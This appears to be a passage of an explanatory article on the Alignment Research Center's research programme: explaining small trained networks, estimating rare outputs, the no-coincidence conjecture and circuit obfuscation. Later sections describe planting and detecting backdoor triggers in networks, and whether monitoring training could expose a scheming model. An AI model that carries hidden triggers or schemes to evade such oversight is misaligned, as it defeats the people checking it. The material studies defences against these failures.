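| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Much cheaper than sampling |
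| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with more hidden units | Does not match sampling |

With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. The hand-built version has two hidden units. After the first number, x, one unit holds x if x is positive, and the other holds −x if x is negative. After the second number, y, one unit holds y − x if y is larger, and the other holds x − y if x is larger, so whichever unit is above zero identifies the smaller number.

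The trained version does nearly the same thing. The possible pairs (x, y) fall into six regions, and in each one the network compares a multiple of x with a multiple of y. In four regions, the comparison always gives the right answer. In the other two, x and y can be almost equal, so the multipliers need to match. They match to within about 1 part in 2,048, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

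ARC also has a measure of full understanding, called surprise accounting. It works much like Hilton's counting rule. Every time an explanation relies on a check that could have gone either way, it costs one bit of surprise. Anything the explanation leaves unexplained about the accuracy costs more. For the network with ten weights, the total is about 40 bits:

- 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights;
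- 4 for the four regions where the comparison is always right;
- 22 for the two close matches.

Getting 10,000 pairs right by guessing would be 10,000 bits of surprise. Training selects weights from many possibilities, so we should expect some surprise to remain even with an explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if this selection can account for all the remaining surprise, and thinks 40 remaining bits plausibly meets that standard.

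Checking regions one by one would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The explanation would soon need more bits than the weights. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and thinks it more or less fully understands the network.

The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden units, and ARC has worked out roughly what five of them do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. Leaving out a position lowers the maximum only if that position held the largest number, and the new maximum is then the second largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network with 22 hidden units that is more accurate than the trained one. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network are densely connected to other units, and the errors in ARC's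 approximations grow for the more complicated units.

Sampling is hard to match even on this network. A thousand runs take about three million multiplications and give the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC has set a public challenge to find a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling on this network, which it would consider "a major research breakthrough". Because an estimate for one network could be right by luck, ARC suggests testing each method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights.

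ARC's hand-built network shows that the task has a short solution, but the claim is about the solution that training found. The failure so far to explain the trained network doesn't show that it has no short explanation, because nobody could search through every text as long as the list of weights. No single network could refute the claim anyway, for the same reason that no single circuit could refute ARC's conjecture.

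How explanations grow with network size would be better evidence. The claim would look doubtful if the best explanations kept growing faster than the networks despite serious work on many sizes, and much stronger if one algorithm matched sampling on a network with 432 weights and on larger ones. The three networks ARC has studied closely don't establish either trend, especially since it analysed them largely by hand.

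### Training one layer of two

The Alignment Research Center has also studied trained networks theoretically, using a network with one very wide hidden layer in which the first layer of weights stays random and only the second is trained. Cumulant propagation can fail on this network because it saves time by leaving out high-order cumulants, and some choices of second-layer weights make those cumulants large.

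ARC instead proposes approximating the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs, and giving the polynomial's coefficients as advice. The second layer has one weight for each hidden unit, so the advice can contain about as many numbers as there are hidden units. With 100 inputs, a full table of coefficients for products of three inputs has a million entries, which would fit if the network had a few million hidden units. ARC believes a program could learn these tables while the network is training.

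Using the advice is harder. To get from the coefficients to the network's average output, ARC has to add up an infinite series whose terms each combine several copies of the tables. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For hidden layers that are merely large, ARC was still looking in 2025 for a way to recognise which terms it could ignore. In this case, a sufficiently short explanation seems to exist, but no algorithm can yet use it fast enough.

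This problem is probably simpler than the ones that matter in practice, where training changes every layer. The Alignment Research Center had not completely solved even this one, judging by its 2026 overview.

### Rare outputs in language models

ARC's current programme grew out of work on language models. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two ways of estimating how often small language models would produce a particular word that was too rare to show up in an ordinary sample.

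Importance sampling searches for inputs that make a rare word more likely, tests those inputs more often, and then corrects for having favoured them. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal activations, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the rare word. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

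Hilton presents this work in the talk *Low probability estimation*. According to the talk's published summary, the team then moved on to theory and simpler models, including networks with random weights. This led to the matching sampling principle.

The 2024 results show that information from inside a model can improve an estimate, but neither method is mechanistic in ARC's sense. Importance sampling depends on finding suitable inputs, so it could miss a word that appears only after a password nobody can guess. Activation extrapolation assumes that activations on untested inputs follow the same distribution as those on tested inputs. Success with these methods is therefore not evidence that anyone has explained the models' behaviour.

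### How much of a large model can features explain?

To study larger language models, researchers often train a second network to translate activations into a short list of active features. Each feature has a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". An attribution graph then traces how the features in a prompt lead to the model's output. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that these graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In related tests on a smaller model, they replaced part of the model's computation with features, and the most likely next word stayed the same for about half the prompts.

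These figures are hard to compare with ARC's standard, which doesn't require an explanation to satisfy a human reader. A graph that satisfies a reader might also leave out much of the computation.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether features stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. In one example, the original sentence activated features about growing a pathogen, but after a small change the main features were about workplace culture. Across five open models, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording. When they replaced one word with a synonym, 11 to 18 of the 20 typically remained, depending on the model and the type of feature. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, 5 to 14 remained.

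Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2, the oldest of the five, changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time when one word was replaced with a synonym.

But some of it comes from the feature networks, as a further experiment on one layer of GPT-2 shows. Ladner and Althoff retrained the feature network to stay accurate on reworded sentences. The largest error they could not rule out fell by about 90%, and the number of active features fell by 81%, to about 14. The description became both shorter and more reliable, although GPT-2 itself had not changed. As with the shuffling networks, much of the earlier error came from the method. Even so, the researchers could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive every rewording they considered.

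ARC's own test for a language model would be to predict a number. *Returning to ARC* gives the example of how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from 2026, correctly answers randomly generated simple maths problems. We can easily measure this rate by running the model, but nobody can calculate it by analysing how the model works. Paul Christiano thinks this is because the model is so complex, and still considers it very likely that an explanation exists.

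The successes with small networks give limited support to that view. The researchers already knew the mathematics of finding a maximum, adding on a clock and combining shuffles, so they knew roughly what structure to look for. Nobody has a similar theory of everything a language model does. The largest network in AlgZoo that ARC more or less understands is also about 30 billion times smaller than a model with a trillion weights.

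Failures on small networks are more likely to carry over to larger ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC argues that anyone who hopes to explain a language model fully must first be able to explain networks like these. If a network with 432 weights remains unexplained, that will be a bad sign for larger models, whether the cause is the network itself or the methods used to study it.

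## Explanations that exist but may be impossible to find

A trained network or a circuit could have a short explanation that nobody ever finds. The computational no-coincidence conjecture allows for this, because it requires good advice to exist for every circuit with P, however long that advice would take to find. ARC's safety plan also needs the explanation to be found, because an algorithm can't use it otherwise.

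Cryptography relies on the same gap. Suppose we multiply two 300-digit primes and publish the product. The two primes are a short explanation of why the product isn't prime, and anyone can check them in a moment. But no published method can recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC describes an earlier version of its plan and lists finding explanations as one of three major challenges. ARC had some intuition about why the other two should be possible. It had no simple argument that finding explanations would be feasible, and called this the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

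### Hiding how a program works

An obfuscator rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing its behaviour. Cryptographers have proved that no obfuscator can hide everything about every program, so they aim for a weaker guarantee called indistinguishability obfuscation. Under this guarantee, if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time algorithm given the obfuscated version of one can tell which program it came from noticeably better than by guessing.

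The obfuscated program doesn't have to look complicated. If P equalled NP, an obfuscator could find the smallest circuits that behave like the given one and output the first in alphabetical order. Equivalent circuits would then give identical results, so no one could tell from them how the originals were written. Canetti and colleagues note that if P and NP differ, as most theorists believe, indistinguishability obfuscation can provide public-key encryption and many other cryptographic tools.

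Attackers broke many of the early proposals. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published the first construction based on fairly well-understood assumptions, but such methods make programs far too large and slow for practical use.

### Mixing a circuit a few gates at a time

The 2024 proposal by Canetti and colleagues is much simpler. It repeatedly picks a small group of connected gates in a reversible circuit and replaces it with a random group that does the same job. Suppose one gate flips wire 2 if wire 1 carries a 1, and the next flips wire 3 if wire 2 carries a 1. Three gates can replace these two:

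1. Flip wire 3 if wire 2 carries a 1.
2. Flip wire 3 if wire 1 carries a 1.
3. Flip wire 2 if wire 1 carries a 1.

In the first stage, each replacement has more gates than the group it replaces. An attacker could still look for small groups that have a shorter equivalent and shrink them again, so the second stage replaces larger groups with others of the same size. This is meant to spread the surplus gates over wider and wider areas, until no small group can be shortened.

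Canetti and colleagues offer only informal arguments that the mixing is secure. But they prove that, if a new assumption about pseudorandomness is true, anyone who can hide short random circuits well enough can build an obfuscator for all circuits.

The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which of two methods was used to choose a long circuit that behaves like a given short one. The first method is to pick at random from all circuits of the chosen length that behave this way. The second starts by cutting the given circuit in two and inserting a random circuit followed by its reverse. These cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged. We then cut between the random circuit and its reverse, replace each half with a random long circuit that behaves like it, and join the two replacements.

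This is hard to test because nobody knows an efficient way to draw circuits by either method. We can't even efficiently confirm that a given circuit leaves every input unchanged. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumption is false, there may be no efficient way to show it.

### Why obfuscation doesn't refute the conjecture

Suppose two ciphers each scramble the strings ending in n zeros among themselves, and all other strings among themselves. A circuit applies the first cipher, flips the last bit, and applies the second. An input ending in n zeros still ends in n zeros after the first cipher. The flip makes it end in a one, and the second cipher can't turn it back into a string ending in n zeros, so the circuit has P. With good ciphers, someone who saw only inputs and outputs would need about 2ⁿ tries to tell the circuit from a random permutation.

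If we obfuscate this circuit, a verifier might not be able to see either the ciphers or the flip. But the advice can be the original circuit, a short proof that the original has P, and the random choices the obfuscator made. The verifier checks the proof, runs the obfuscator again with the same choices, and confirms that it produces the given circuit gate for gate. Since the obfuscator never changes a circuit's behaviour, the given circuit has P too, so this check never leads the verifier to accept a circuit that lacks P.

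Nobody appears to have published this argument about ARC's conjecture, but it follows from the definitions. *Cryptography meets worst-case complexity* (Ilango and Lombardi, 2025) describes a brute-force attack that uses the same check, in which an attacker guesses the random choices and sees whether they reproduce the obfuscated program. With 128 random bits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities to try. The advice therefore exists, but someone who has only the finished circuit may have no realistic way to find it. Destroying the builder's record doesn't affect the conjecture, because the advice still exists.

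For a circuit with 100 wires, the mixing process takes about 10¹⁰ steps and produces about 10⁸ gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Recording where each step begins takes about 27 bits per step, or 270 billion bits in all, over a hundred times the length of the finished circuit's description. The conjecture allows a record this long, though ARC expects much shorter advice to be enough.

Much less advice is often enough, because the verifier is allowed to make mistakes. Suppose the original circuit has 300 wires and takes a million bits to write down, while the obfuscated version takes 40 million. The advice can be the original alone. The verifier runs both circuits on the same 4,000 fixed inputs, which gives 1.2 million bits of output from each, and accepts if all the outputs agree. If a random circuit's outputs behave like random strings, each possible original agrees with it with probability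 2^(−1,200,000). There are at most 2^1,000,000 possible originals, so the chance that any of them agrees is at most about 1 in 10^60,000.

This covers every circuit with P that has a much shorter equivalent. That includes circuits drawn at random from all the long versions of a short one, although nobody knows how to generate such circuits. But the verifier checks only that the circuit is unusually compressible, which doesn't explain why it has P. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its formal statement allows verifiers whose advice can't naturally be read as a description of structure.

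### What would threaten it

A construction record is useless if random circuits have equally good records. Any circuit could have come from mixing another circuit of the same length, so a record of such mixing proves nothing unless the starting circuit has some feature that random circuits lack, such as being much shorter or provably having P.

A counterexample would therefore need circuits with P that have no much shorter equivalent, that no fast process guaranteeing P could have produced, and that lack every other recognisable kind of structure. By the default estimate, no large circuit should have P by luck, so something about the gates would have to force P without having a short description. Nobody has shown whether such circuits exist. Obfuscating the circuits built from formulas would not produce them, because the record of the obfuscation could serve as advice.

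### Hidden behaviour in networks

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone who trains a network for a client can plant hidden behaviour in it. The network works normally except on inputs that carry a secret signal. For some simple kinds of network, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the altered network from an honestly trained one, even by inspecting all the weights.

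Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2025) asked when a defender can at least recognise the signal as it arrives. In their game, an attacker takes a function and a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger but stays the same on nearly all other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which.

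If the family of possible functions is easy to learn from examples, the defender can run the function it was given on many random inputs, train a new function on the results, and compare the two on the suspicious input. The alteration affects so few inputs that it almost certainly doesn't show up in the examples. The new function therefore resembles the original and will probably differ from the altered version on the trigger.

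Defence can also be possible where learning is harder. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches an answer. When inputs are random, an altered tree typically needs an unusually large number of tests to answer the trigger, so the defender only needs to count them. Changing an answer that the tree reaches after few tests would affect too many other inputs.

For circuits of polynomial size, the result depends on the defender's computing power. With unlimited power, the defender wins if the alteration affects a small enough share of inputs. An efficient defender can't win in general if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. In that case, the circuit still contains the information needed to spot the trigger, but extracting it would take too long.

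### Recording structure as it forms

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts in its 2026 overview that, if someone could obfuscate a network's weights in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by watching all of training, because anything hidden in the weights got there through a series of calculations, each of which an observer can follow as it happens.

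Each time the model learned something, an explaining program would add it to the advice. This could be a scientific fact, such as that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer, or a rule of thumb about which moves to consider in the board game Go. If the model later made a harmful plan using a fact that no human knew, the estimate of the risk of catastrophe could still account for that fact. ARC thinks that extracting all such facts from a finished model is completely infeasible, but that a program could likely collect them during training.

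Some people have asked whether this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest. The overview's author, Michael Winer, thinks this is "very loosely correct". He expects developers to use the explanation to align the original network, then deploy that network for economic reasons.

ARC's plan requires access to training from the beginning. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi imagines a company that only adapts a model it made in 2024 and no longer trains new ones from scratch. ARC would have missed the stage at which most of the model's structure formed. Matolcsi believes ARC's position was that this could be fatal to its plans, and that it might have to ask the company to start again with a new model.

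### Can an explainer keep up?

Like AlphaZero, any trained network has a construction record, though most records must include the training data. For a circuit, a record like this can be enough, because the verifier may take any polynomial amount of time. An estimator for networks has much less time. Suppose training took 10²⁶ operations and one run of the finished network takes 2 × 10¹². Repeating the training would take as much computation as 50 trillion runs, which sampling could use to measure events as rare as one in a trillion.

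A network with a trillion weights would have used 100 trillion operations of training per weight, but the explanation can be only about as long as the list of weights. The explainer therefore has to condense what it observes, and to keep pace with training, it has to do so in roughly the same time.

One reason for optimism is that training involves a similar task. A supporter of the approach, commenting on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, pointed out that training already determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives from a more general theory. Nobody programs these choices, which result from lowering the loss. The supporter hoped that a suitable measure of explanation quality would lead an explainer to the same choices. Deception would then need an explanation, because a model that deceives on purpose has not memorised its deceptive behaviour as a fact.

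Matolcsi was not persuaded, because ordinary training only has to produce a model that performs well, and a scheming model may do that. The explainer would have to uncover the scheming even when this didn't improve predictions, without wasting effort on countless other details that don't affect performance either.

By 2026, ARC thought it could avoid this difficulty. In a reply to Matolcsi, an ARC researcher described an explanation that covers the model's learned structure as a whole, rather than one written to answer particular questions. The explanation leaves out unstructured details, which the estimator works out later if time allows. The explainer would then not have to choose which behaviours to focus on, at least when everything being explained is pure computation.

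The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes, but has not shown, that an explainer can find an adequate explanation within whatever time or memory limits apply to training. ARC wrote in its 2025 progress report that it is unclear whether the explainer would have enough time if the explanation is a compressed description of the weights. Training might produce a structure quickly, while finding a shorter description of it might take much longer.

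### Lucky networks and advice taken on trust

An earlier example was a network chosen from a million random ones because it had the highest average output. If the averages follow a bell curve, the winner should be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. An explainer that watched the search can report how the network was chosen. The estimator then raises its estimate by that amount and is typically off by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

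The estimator has to accept this report without verifying it. It could repeat the search if it had the seed, but that would take as long as the original. The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons for accepting such advice anyway. First, the formal goal requires the estimates to be accurate on average over the random choices made in training, whether or not anyone can verify the explanation. Second, the explainer may have no short way to prove that a network was unlucky, even after observing the search that selected it.

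ARC extends this to cases without an explainer. It thinks that if an all-knowing adversary chose the worst possible weights, the advice may simply be that the weights were chosen this way.

How the weights were selected is a reason in the sense used for Gowers's principle, because it changes what we should expect. But it is a fact about the network's history, and two identical networks could have different histories. Someone who found the weights on a disk could not tell whether they were the best of a million draws or the first. In these cases, ARC's version of the claim is weaker than the idea that surprising behaviour always comes from structure in the network itself.

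Trust in the advice also depends on who wrote it. Developers have no reason to suspect a program they wrote and ran themselves of inventing a lucky search, but a company that wants its model approved might invent one. An estimator could still reject claims of a search that would take too long for any computer to run, such as a claim that drawing weights at random produced the digit-recognition network.
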